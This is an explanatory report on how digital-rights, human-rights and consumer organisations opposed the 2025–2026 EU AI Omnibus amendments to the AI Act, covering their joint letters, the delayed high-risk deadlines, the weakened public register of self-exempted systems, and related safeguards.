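# Civil society opposition to reopening the EU AI Act through the digital omnibus

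## The AI Act, the proposal to amend it, and the organisations that objected

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to apply later, in stages, to give companies and authorities time to prepare. In November 2025, more than eight months before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply, the European Commission proposed to amend it. Digital-rights, human-rights and consumer organisations opposed the plan, many of them before the Commission had published anything. The amendments nevertheless became law in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Both the proposal and the resulting regulation are usually called the AI Omnibus.

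### How the Act works

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and permits high-risk systems only under strict requirements. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main requirement is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act leaves nearly all other uses alone, but it has separate rules for large general-purpose models.

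Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. These duties cover risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring. The deployer, such as an employer or police force that uses the system in its own work, has fewer duties.

A system can be high-risk under either Annex I or Annex III of the Act. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those covering medical devices, lifts and toys. AI is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to check the product. AI that controls a safety function in a lift is one example. Annex III lists fields of use, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education,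 access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Software that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt its own system from the high-risk duties if it concludes that the system, although it belongs to a field listed in Annex III, poses no significant risk. The provider does not need prior approval from any authority, but Article 49(2) requires it to register the exemption in a public EU database. The Commission's proposal would have deleted this registration requirement.

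The Act takes effect in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 for those under Annex III and a year later for those under Annex I. The paper *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), describes the August 2026 stage as the biggest block of obligations in the law. The AI Omnibus legislation moved the high-risk dates to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

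### What an omnibus is, and how this one passed

An omnibus law amends several existing laws at once. The Commission has proposed ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects including sustainability, farming, chemicals and defence readiness. The Council's announcement of the AI law, in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), traces the programme to two reports on Europe's economy by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and to a declaration in Budapest in November 2024 that called for a "simplification revolution" to reduce paperwork for businesses.

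The digital package of 19 November 2025 had two parts. The AI Omnibus covered the AI Act and a change to civil aviation rules. The Data Omnibus would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the ePrivacy rules on the confidentiality of communications, and other data laws.

Competitiveness was the general reason for the package, but there was also a practical reason to amend the AI Act. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Niestadt (2026) points to delays in naming the national authorities that were to enforce the Act and in publishing harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to comply. These delays are a real argument for postponing the Act's deadlines, which Brussels calls "stopping the clock", but much less obviously one for reopening the Act, which here means changing what an adopted law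 requires. Much of the dispute is about this difference.

Lawyers and campaigners disagreed about which of these the Commission had proposed. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's briefing, the proposal dealt only with timing and procedure and left the Act's risk structure, categories and substantive obligations untouched. This is fair as to the categories, but it fits poorly with the proposal to delete the Article 49(2) duty rather than delay it.

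Parliament and Council then dealt with the AI part before the Data Omnibus because, as White & Case explain, the new dates had to take effect before 2 August 2026. Both institutions settled their positions in March 2026. Their negotiators, meeting with the Commission in closed three-way talks known as a trilogue, reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament's two lead committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026) reported. The full Parliament followed on 16 June. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

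European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that the plenary vote was 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Abstentions rose from 13% of the committee vote to 27% of the plenary vote, so the text lost some goodwill between the two. Not all of that loss can be credited to the campaign. Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that Patriots for Europe, a group of the nationalist right, had refused to support the compromise, and that the French members of the liberal and socialist groups had largely abstained. These parties agree on little else and probably abstained for different reasons.

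### The organisations and their letters

Five organisations appear repeatedly in the campaign. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a Brussels-based network of European digital-rights groups that works on privacy, surveillance and the regulation of technology companies. Access Now is an international group that defends the digital rights of people at risk and runs a security helpline for activists and journalists. Amnesty International, the human-rights movement, deals with AI mostly in its work on surveillance and on discrimination in policing and welfare. BEUC is the federation of Europe's national consumer organisations and represents them before the EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory researches corporate lobbying in Brussels. In June 2025 it joined a complaint to the European Ombudsman over a conflict of interest at the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act.

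All five signed the first joint letter, on 9 July 2025, when industry was pressing for a pause and member states had begun to discuss one in the Council. In 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), 43 organisations and nine individuals, most of them academics, told three commissioners that they "firmly oppose any attempt to delay or re-open the AI Act". No later letter on the Act took so broad a position, since this one opposed new dates as well as new content. The signatories did welcome efforts to make the EU's digital laws clearer and more coherent, but asked that any proposal rest on evidence, an impact assessment and a public consultation. They also wanted the Commission to set up the Advisory Forum, which the Act had promised as civil society's formal voice but which did not yet exist.

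By November a draft of the package had leaked. On 11 November, eight days before the Commission published the package, 127 organisations issued a second letter, according to Agence Europe's *Digital Omnibus*, and the number later rose to 133. The letter, EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, asks the Commission to "halt any attempts to reopen" the GDPR, the ePrivacy framework, the AI Act and other core digital protections; to recommit to enforcing the existing rules; and to involve civil society and affected communities properly. It covers much more than AI, which partly explains the number of signatories. They include trade unions, environmental groups and privacy lawyers with no particular stake in the AI Act. BEUC did not sign, though one of its members, the Norwegian Consumer Council, did. BEUC had written separately to warn that the package would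 deregulate privacy and AI, according to MLex's *EU 'digital omnibus' plan risks gutting GDPR and AI Act*.

After the Commission published its proposal, organisations addressed their letters to the legislators who could amend it. On 10 February 2026, three days before Parliament's deadline for amendments, 52 organisations and eight individuals asked members of Parliament and national governments to keep the registration duty in Article 49(2). Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* lists the paragraphs of the proposal to delete for this purpose (6, 14 and 32) and does not call for the rest to be rejected.

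The next joint letter made a far more sweeping demand. On 15 April, with the trilogue about to begin, 41 organisations called on all three institutions "to reject the AI Omnibus on grounds of procedure and substance". Most of the letter, EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026), nonetheless concerns particular clauses. The signatories welcomed Parliament and Council's decision to keep the registration duty but complained that the database would hold less information than before. They also objected to weaker powers for fundamental rights bodies (equality bodies and similar authorities that may demand documents on high-risk systems) and to Parliament's plan to rearrange Annex I. A week earlier, about thirty organisations had written about that annex alone, according to Agence Europe's *Thirty European organisations call for Annex I of AI Act to be safeguarded*.

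The deal of 7 May left little to negotiate, so in practice the choice was to accept or reject it. In June, nine organisations called for rejection. Amnesty International's *EU* (2026) lists them as Amnesty, EDRi, Access Now, ARTICLE 19, Lafede, AlgorithmWatch, Politiscope, Danes je nov dan and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. They said the proposal "should never have been put forward".

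| Letter | Signatories | Headline demand | EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty | BEUC | Corporate Europe Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | 43 organisations, 9 individuals | Neither delay nor reopen the AI Act | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| 11 November 2025 | 127 organisations, later 133 | Halt any reopening of the GDPR, ePrivacy rules or AI Act | Signed | No | Signed |
| 10 February 2026 | 52 organisations, 8 individuals | Keep Article 49(2) | Signed | Signed | Signed |
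| 15 April 2026 | 41 organisations | Reject the AI Omnibus | Signed | No | No |
| June 2026 | 9 organisations | Vote down the agreed text | Signed | No | No |

The drop from 133 signatories in November to nine in June does not necessarily show a loss of support, because the two letters are hard to compare. The November letter covered half of the EU's digital law, while the June letter was a short statement by a core group that referred readers to a longer analysis. An organisation's absence doesn't prove disagreement either. Corporate Europe Observatory could have been absent from the last two letters for many reasons, including that its staff were busy with other work. BEUC's absence is easier to interpret, because it was publishing its own recommendations throughout this period.

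A further coalition letter, published on 19 November 2026, a year to the day after the proposal, targets the Data Omnibus rather than the changes to the AI Act. *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by France's Human Rights League (LDH), asks EU legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights in the name of simplification. The signatories, who include consumer associations, trade unions, researchers and companies, say the Data Omnibus would weaken data protection and the confidentiality of communications. They treat the "race for data for AI" as a pretext for loosening privacy law. heise online's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a news item of 30 November that seems to describe the same appeal, summarises the demand as rejection of the contested parts of the package rather than all of it.

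The turn towards data law had begun earlier. On 16 June, the day Parliament passed the AI Omnibus, The Good Lobby's *Digital simplification must not become deregulation* (2026) announced a letter from more than 20 organisations to member states about the GDPR and ePrivacy. The proposal to amend those laws is still pending. Member states agreed their position on 21 October (Rudl, *Digitaler Omnibus*, netzpolitik.org, 2026), and by mid-November members of Parliament had tabled 1,840 amendments (Alexandersson, *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler*, 2026).

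### Rejection and repair

EDRi's *AI Omnibus*, published in February 2026, calls first for Parliament and Council to reject the proposal entirely, because of how the Commission had prepared it and because there was not yet evidence of how such a new law was working. "Failing that", it calls for crucial improvements. EDRi could therefore sign a letter about one article in February and a call for outright rejection in April without contradicting itself. But the fallback may have made it easier for legislators to restore the registration duty, feel that the critics had been heard, and then vote for everything else.

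BEUC started from the same position. It signed the July 2025 letter, and its position paper of 5 February, *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that reopening the Act exposes consumers to unnecessary risks and more legal uncertainty. But the paper also makes recommendations on the text, and from then on BEUC acted as if it expected the law to pass. When Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026) welcomed the retained registration duty and, more cautiously, a new ban on sexual deepfakes, but criticised the rest. BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), written with three other organisations and published on 6 May, the day before the deal, asked legislators to keep the Act as one framework across all sectors.

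The two organisations also assessed the outcome differently. In *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), BEUC regretted the deal but granted that the negotiations had "blocked the most harmful proposed changes". In *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), EDRi acknowledged this too and counted the threat to the registration duty among the worst averted, but still concluded that Parliament should vote the text down. They disagreed less about the contents than about what to do with a bad law that had become somewhat better. EDRi also considered the precedent a harm that no amendment could repair, because if legislators can rewrite a digital law before it applies, companies can treat the waiting period as a second chance to lobby.

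In February 2026 children's-rights organisations wrote to Parliament asking it to use the AI Omnibus to ban "nudifying" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The first signatory listed in Eurochild's *Joint Letter EP Digital Omnibus on AI February 2026* (2026), the 5Rights Foundation, had also signed the July 2025 letter against any reopening. The final law contains such a ban. EDRi called the harm real and severe but objected to legislators adding prohibitions at the last minute to a file that the Commission had presented as technical. This position is consistent but hard to defend to a parent, because keeping the Act unchanged meant going without the ban, at least until the Act's own procedure for reviewing its prohibitions produced one.

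Organisations willing to amend the text did not necessarily accept a delay. BEUC's *AI Omnibus* (2026), its advice to the negotiators of 27 April, opposes the proposed delay and asks for changes elsewhere. It is also possible to accept a strictly limited postponement while refusing any change to the Act's content.

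## Whether the rules for high-risk systems should be delayed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until after it had decided that companies had the tools they needed to comply. These tools could include harmonised standards, Commission guidelines and "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt where standards are missing. The duties would begin six months after the decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. Without a decision, they would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

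If the Commission had taken its decision on 1 February 2027, recruitment software would have had to comply from 1 August 2027, and safety AI in a lift from 1 February 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have changed nothing for Annex III systems, because the final date would have come before the six months ended.

Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act for Parliament during the original negotiations, argued on the day of the proposal that under this mechanism a company wanting more time would do its best to delay the standards (*First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli, 2025). BEUC complained that consumers could not know when their protections would begin. Parliament and Council removed the mechanism. The text they adopted (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps only the two final dates, so both groups of systems get the longest delay that the Commission had proposed.

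| Duties | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

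The law firm Cooley also counts 16 months for Annex III. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the joint paper of the nine organisations that called for rejection in June, mistakenly gives 15.

### The case for more time

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. A system must be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but the Act does not set an acceptable error rate or specify what the person overseeing the system must be able to see. Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting, are supposed to supply this detail. A provider that follows the finished standards can rely on them as proof of compliance, instead of showing separately that it meets each requirement.

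By November 2025 the standards were late, and the Commission listed twelve sets of guidelines it was still preparing, including one on how to tell whether a system is high-risk. A company could therefore be less than nine months from the deadline and unsure whether the duties would apply to it. Member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would check certain products. The Commission concluded that the added costs of keeping the August 2026 date would outweigh the benefits.

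That is a serious case, but it doesn't show that companies needed the standards to comply. Caroli points out that the standards are voluntary and that a provider can show compliance in other ways. Those would have been more expensive and less certain, particularly for a small company without lawyers to interpret "appropriate" accuracy. In her view, the law could not function without national enforcement authorities, which made the governments' delays a bigger problem than the missing standards.

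The shortage of bodies approved to check AI systems was also less of a reason to delay the rules for Annex III systems than for Annex I systems. The recitals published by the Council of the EU indicate that biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside check. Providers of recruitment or credit-scoring software assess their own systems, so they did not have to wait for more bodies to be approved.

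### Who was to blame for the late standards

In the July 2025 letter, which the 5Rights Foundation published, the signatories said industry was "mainly responsible" for the standards being late. They therefore called it "especially regrettable" that parts of industry were using that lateness to demand a delay to the rules.

They gave no source for this accusation, though they cited Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* for the related claim that industry heavily influences the standards process. BEUC repeated the accusation in February 2026 and attributed it to civil society and standardisation organisations, but it cited the July letter, which it had itself signed, so neither document provides independent evidence.

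The accusation that companies slowed the standards down could still be true. Companies send many of the experts who write technical standards, and some of those companies had an interest in delay. But a company might instead use its influence to get a weak standard quickly, since a finished standard would make its own compliance easier to prove. Neither the letter nor BEUC's paper cites minutes showing that company delegates had held up drafts, which would be good evidence of obstruction. Caroli's point about incentives isn't evidence of past obstruction either, because it concerns what companies might do under the Commission's mechanism.

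Even proof that companies had obstructed the standards would have answered only part of the Commission's argument, because companies do not appoint national authorities or write the Commission's guidelines. The standards would also still have been missing in August 2026, both for a small software company that had never sent anyone to a committee and for a large one that had spent years obstructing the work. The accusation does support the narrower point that legislators should be wary of rewarding lateness, because the same companies may be late again.

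### Guidance, staff and the people affected

EDRi and its co-signatories argued that the proper remedy for missing guidance was to provide it, along with well-funded authorities, usable compliance tools and a clear timetable. They added that a delay would not give companies the legal certainty they wanted, because they would still have to prepare for the same duties. BEUC thought a pause would undermine the work of responsible businesses that had already begun to comply.

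This argument was good in July 2025, with more than a year to go, but much weaker by June 2026. If Parliament had voted the law down on 16 June, as EDRi urged, the Annex III duties would have begun less than seven weeks later, and no amount of funding could have produced the standards by then. The Commission was responsible for the lost time because it waited until November 2025 to propose anything, but the legislators still had to decide what should happen in August.

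A delay harms the people these systems assess. EDRi says use of AI is growing in workplaces, public services, health, education, policing, migration and the courts. BEUC stresses that people who do not know a system has assessed them cannot ask for an explanation or complain. Data protection and equality law still apply to a biased hiring tool, but they do not require its provider to test and document it in the way the Act does.

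It is hard to say how much protection the original date would have given. In member states without a working authority, nobody would have checked compliance. Some of the duties would have helped anyway, because a provider that expects an inspection in a year or two has a reason to test its system now. On balance, the organisations were right that delay would reduce protection, but the Commission was also right that applying the rules in August 2026 would have achieved less than the Act promised. Neither point settles whether the delay should have been sixteen months.

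### Systems already on the market

The new dates also exempt some systems from the high-risk duties for much longer than sixteen months. Under Article 111(2), which was already in the 2024 Act, the duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before they began, unless its design later changes significantly. By moving the start of the Annex III duties from August 2026 to December 2027, legislators extended this exemption to systems that enter the market between those dates.

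Two recruitment tools that rank job applicants in the same way could face different rules because one provider first sold its tool in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. The January tool would have to meet all the high-risk requirements from the start. The November tool would still be exempt in 2035 if its provider made no significant change to the design. The provider could also keep selling it to new customers, because the recitals in the Council of the EU's text extend the exemption to every unit of the same type and model once one unit has lawfully reached the market. An employer could buy either tool in 2029, but only applicants ranked by the January tool would have the Act's high-risk safeguards.

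Under the original date, both tools would have had to comply. For a system first sold between August 2026 and December 2027, the delay may therefore be permanent. EDRi warned that this gives providers a reason to put systems on the market before the deadline. It is too early to know whether they will, but the incentive is clear. This seems a better objection to the delay than the one about who held up the standards.

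The exemption is limited, since software rarely stays the same for long. A provider that substantially redesigns its ranking method in 2029 will lose it. EDRi describes the test for losing the exemption as "substantial modifications", while Article 111(2) refers to "significant changes in their designs", and a provider and an authority could easily disagree about whether a retrained model has a new design. The rule could also discourage providers from fixing faults in exempt tools if the repairs would bring those tools under the Act.

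In its April 2026 advice to the negotiators, BEUC opposed extending this exemption, but the Commission's proposed wording on units of the same type and model survived almost unchanged.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. This date was already in the 2024 Act and belongs to the rule on systems already on the market. Cooley lists it as a deferral from August 2026, which makes it look like a general four-year reprieve for the public sector. If a public job centre had bought the November 2027 tool in a version made for public authorities, that version would have to comply by August 2030, while a private recruitment agency could keep using its own version indefinitely. A system for public authorities first sold in January 2028 would have to comply at once.

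### Who accepted a delay

The Polish presidency of the Council suggested a pause in June 2025. The July letter's signatories opposed any delay, so they had already rejected a pause when the Commission proposed broader changes. EDRi and the eight organisations that joined its June 2026 paper still opposed the delay. The February 2026 letter contained no request that legislators delete the new dates, but it dealt only with Article 49(2), so the omission does not show that its signatories accepted the delay.

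BEUC came closest to accepting a delay. In its February paper, it recommended reconsidering the extensions, but asked that if legislators went ahead, any extension should "be unconditional, strictly limited in time, and non-renewable". "Unconditional" meant that the new dates should not depend on a later Commission decision. In April BEUC again opposed the delay and asked that it be unconditional and non-renewable. BEUC did not support a postponement, and set these conditions because it expected to lose.

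The final law meets most of them. The dates are fixed and no longer depend on the Commission. But the law does not bar another extension, and it could hardly do so effectively, since Parliament and Council can always amend it. The closest it comes is a recital under which the Commission should have the supporting tools ready in time "to avoid further delays". Fixed dates also mean that the duties cannot start earlier without another amendment, even if the standards are finished early. The Commission's mechanism would have allowed an earlier start. Companies, too, find a fixed date easier to plan for, so the adoption of fixed dates is weak evidence that BEUC persuaded anyone.

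The third possible position, a short delay and no other change, was legally workable. Caroli explained in November 2025 that the Commission could have amended only Article 113, which sets the dates, in a separate "quick fix" that might have passed in a couple of months. The rest of the AI Omnibus could then have followed on a separate timetable. She warned that the Commission was putting Parliament and Council under heavy pressure to finish by August by combining everything in one proposal.

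None of the main coalition papers proposes passing the delay separately. The July letter and EDRi's June paper do not mention the idea, and BEUC's conditions concern only the form of the delay. The organisations had a reason to avoid proposing it, since asking for a small delay would have conceded the principle they were defending. But a separate delay might have helped them. Once the new dates were settled, legislators could have argued about registration, sensitive data and machinery without a deadline that made rejecting the whole text so risky. It is unclear whether the Commission would have agreed to split its proposal.

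### Labels for AI-generated content

BEUC separately asked in February that, "at the very minimum", the duties to label high-risk and generative AI systems and to explain AI-based decisions should apply from the original date. The request included Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as artificial.

BEUC overstated the Commission's proposal when it described it as suspending the labelling duties for generative AI. The Commission had proposed six extra months for marking, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. New systems had to comply from that day, as did chatbots that must disclose that they are machines. But the exception still covered most of what BEUC was worried about, because it included the systems people were already using.

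By April it had moved to Parliament's date of November 2026. The final date was 2 December 2026, two months earlier than the Commission had wanted and four months later than the Act originally required.

### The opposite complaint

Some critics thought the law changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on Verfassungsblog on 1 September 2026, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that legislators only gave themselves more time. She approves of the new ban on sexual deepfakes because it identifies and fixes a specific problem, and she wishes legislators had treated the rest of the Act the same way.

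Her best example is the standards, which CEN and CENELEC were still working on in September and which are meant to apply across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education. She argues that a standard that works in one of these fields may be nearly meaningless in another, a problem that more time does not solve. The amendments also allow one body to check a product under both the AI Act and the relevant product-safety law. She accepts that this is simpler in theory, but few bodies are qualified to do both. She concludes that the law gives everyone more time but leaves them uncertain.

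Raposo and EDRi agree that the delay does not create legal certainty, but they disagree about nearly everything that follows from this. EDRi wanted the Commission to support the Act as adopted, whereas Raposo wants changes to its design, which would mean reopening it further. She also rejects the assumption that more complex rules protect people better, arguing that uncertainty favours companies with the money and lawyers to manage it. This is a fair challenge to the organisations, although it applies less well to a simple duty such as registering a system in a database. More broadly, she warns that the EU could regulate itself out of an AI industry, but she gives no figures on companies or products that the Act has driven away.

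Her doubts about the standards could become urgent before December 2027. The Commission can no longer delay the duties until the standards are ready, so if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or ask legislators for another delay.

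## The public register and other safeguards the groups defended

Besides the new dates, the Commission proposed changes to the Act's requirements. The organisations fought hardest to keep the public register of systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk rules. Legislators kept the register but shortened its entries, and they kept most of the other disputed safeguards in a weaker form.

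### How a provider exempts its own system

A provider that claims under Article 6(3) that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions, must rely on at least one of four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system can never be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their health, finances or behaviour.

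Suppose a company sells welfare offices software that sorts benefit applications into those for routine handling and those for closer examination, and a caseworker then decides every case. Software that assesses eligibility for public benefits falls under Annex III, but the company might claim an exemption because its product only prepares the caseworker's assessment. A claimants' group could answer that people whose applications are flagged wait longer for money they need, and that a caseworker may be more suspicious of them. The company would probably be right if the software only looked for missing documents, but software that used applicants' ages and addresses to predict fraud would be profiling them and could not be exempt. Many products fall between these cases, and the company makes the first decision about whether its own product is exempt.

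The original Act placed two duties on a company that decided its software was not high-risk under Article 6(3). Article 6(4) required the company to document its assessment before selling the software and to show the document to national authorities on request. Article 49(2) required it to register in the public database, with an entry that named the company and the product, described the purpose, identified the Article 6(3) ground, summarised the company's reasons and listed the countries where it sold the software. Entries for policing, migration and border control were to go into a closed section, so the public would not have seen some of the exemptions that most concern human-rights organisations.

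The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) kept the documentation duty and deleted the registration duty, as KIBV (2026), a German AI industry association, had wanted. The Commission reasoned that registering these systems would be a disproportionate burden because they pose no significant risk. This assumes that the provider's conclusion is correct, but at that point nobody outside the company has checked whether the benefits software is harmless, which the register was meant to help people do.

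Authorities could still have asked for the company's assessment but, as EDRi pointed out, they would not necessarily have known which companies to ask. An inspector might have learned of the sorting software only through a complaint or a news report. The documentation duty would have remained, so BEUC overstated its case when it called registration the only transparency and accountability mechanism attached to self-exemption. Registration was, however, the only one visible to the public. It would also have shown how often companies used the exemption and in which sectors, which nobody could learn by requesting documents one at a time.

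### The February letter and the €100 saving

The 60 signatories of the February 2026 letter included independent public authorities as well as campaigners, according to EDRi. They argued that registration stops providers from getting around the Act's core duties, and that deleting it would complicate the law rather than simplify it. Access Now and the other signatories added that responsible companies would lose business to competitors that exempted themselves too readily, and that people affected by a system would lack the information they needed to challenge its exemption.

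The European Commission's own figures support the argument about competition. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the maximum cost of complying with the high-risk rules at around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It puts the cost of registering an exemption at €100. A company that wrongly exempted its product could therefore save about a hundred times the cost of registration.

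The signatories used the €100 figure to argue that deleting the duty would bring almost no benefit. The Commission had reached that figure by assuming that registration takes at most two and a half hours, at €40 an hour. Of the 222,750 EU companies using AI, it assumed that a third also develop it, that a tenth of those make high-risk systems, and that a fifth of those could claim the exemption. That meant at most 1,485 companies would save a total of €148,500 a year, about 0.05% of even the lowest estimate of savings from the whole AI Omnibus.

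These assumptions are rough, and some probably make the total too low. The count excludes companies with fewer than ten employees, including the smallest start-ups. But even ten times as many companies would save only about €1.5 million in total.

BEUC replied to the Commission that providers have to write the assessment anyway, so registering it takes minimal effort. The companies' best counterargument is that publishing a legal argument takes more care than keeping it on file. A cautious company might pay a lawyer to review its public explanation of why the high-risk rules don't apply, and the Commission's estimate of two and a half hours allows little time for that. Even at several times the price, registration would cost far less than complying with the duties the company avoids.

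The EU's data protection authorities agreed with the organisations about the registration duty. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026 that supported the general aim of making the Act easier to apply but advised against deleting the duty. They thought the deletion would make providers less accountable and encourage them to claim the exemption when they shouldn't.

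### What remains in the register

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the duty to register but deleted two items from the entry. The three versions of the law compare as follows for the benefits software.

| | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents its assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorities can request the document | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software appears in the public register | Yes | No | Yes |
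| Entry names the Article 6(3) ground | Yes | No entry | Yes |
| Entry summarises the company's reasons | Yes | No entry | No |
| Entry lists the countries of sale | Yes | No entry | No |

EDRi objects that the entry no longer gives the reasons for the exemption. The entry no longer includes a summary of those reasons, but the company must still name the ground it relies on. A claimants' group could learn that the company considers its software preparatory, but not why, or whether welfare offices in the group's country might be using it.

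Losing the summary matters more to the public than to regulators, who can request the full assessment. Losing the list of countries affects both, since a national authority can no longer use the register to find exempt products on its own market. In April, BEUC asked for entries detailed enough for the public to judge whether an exemption was legitimate, but it did not get them. Parliament and Council call the shorter entry more proportionate but give no figure for the saving, which cannot be large, since the change drops only two answers from a form that takes two and a half hours.

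The database is also late and will reportedly open in the second half of 2027. Article 6 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, so providers may still be able to register on time, but another delay of a few months could leave them with nowhere to register. Article 49(2) requires registration before a system goes on the market, which suggests software already on sale by then may never appear in the register.

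### Sensitive data for detecting bias

EU data protection law forbids the use of data about matters such as ethnicity, health and religion, with limited exceptions. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The Commission's new Article 4a would have extended this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, and lowered the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

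The final law keeps the extension but restores the stricter test. For the companies newly covered, the bias must also be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Companies may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must secure it, keep it from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias and record why they needed it.

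BEUC objected that companies would judge for themselves whether they needed the data and would be tempted to reuse it once they had collected it. EDRi warned that AI tools can re-identify people even after a company has removed names from the data. It was also concerned about systems that are not high-risk, because most of the Act's requirements do not apply to them and regulators would find misuse harder to detect.

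The best reply is that some bias is very hard to find without this data. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the example of a company testing whether its recruitment software ranks CVs differently according to ethnicity, which requires some information about the applicants' ethnicity. BEUC says that other methods can detect bias, but the study it cites as an example concerns algorithmic trading, which is a poor guide to hiring or welfare. The law already requires companies to use suitable alternatives if they exist, though checking that they do is harder.

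The data protection authorities took a middle position. They accepted some extension beyond high-risk systems, but only where the bias could do serious harm, and they wanted to keep the "strictly necessary" test. The final text comes fairly close to this. In April, BEUC had asked for an explicit ban on using the data for other purposes and a statement that most systems outside the high-risk category would not qualify. The final text contains neither, though it does require technical limits on reuse.

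Article 4a already applies, so that providers can look for bias before the high-risk requirements begin. That is sensible, but until December 2027 companies can use the permission without most of the duties that came with it in the original Act.

### Staff training

Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI systems and understand their risks. The Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage companies to train their staff. BEUC answered that a general encouragement would be much harder to enforce or to rely on in a compensation claim. EDRi cited welfare and predictive policing, where untrained staff may be less able to challenge a system's output.

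The Commission's best argument was that the duty was vague and applied to every company using AI, whatever the risk. In a survey that drew 44 responses, 54% of those who answered the question said uncertainty about the duty had caused them extra costs. From this and other evidence, the Commission assumed an average cost of up to €1,000 for each of the 222,750 companies using AI, or almost €223 million a year. This total depends heavily on a guess about the average, and it makes up between half and three-quarters of the savings the Commission expected from the whole AI Omnibus.

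The Commission also pointed out that deployers of high-risk systems would still have to assign human oversight to trained staff. This answers part of EDRi's objection, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027 for systems such as those used in welfare and policing.

The final law keeps a lighter duty on companies, which must take measures to support the development of AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This meets BEUC's minimum demand, a continuing duty on companies, though BEUC had preferred the original wording. The data protection authorities had also wanted companies to keep their responsibility, with public encouragement as an addition. The original duty was not very strict, so the final law changes it less than the Commission's proposal would have.

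### Document access for fundamental rights bodies

Under Article 77 of the original Act, equality bodies and similar authorities could request documents on Annex III systems directly from the companies and public bodies that held them. They now have to go through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or deployer without undue delay.

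BEUC feared that market surveillance authorities would become gatekeepers. EDRi thought the extra step could slow down investigations and weaken independent oversight, especially of systems used by police and migration authorities. The Commission wanted to spare companies duplicate requests. An equality body with few technical staff might also benefit from working with a specialised authority, if the authority answers promptly.

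Legislators met two of BEUC's April demands by requiring access without undue delay and preserving the powers these bodies have under other laws. An equality body that can already demand documents from an employer under national law can still do so, but one without such powers loses more, because the AI Act would have given it direct access for the first time.

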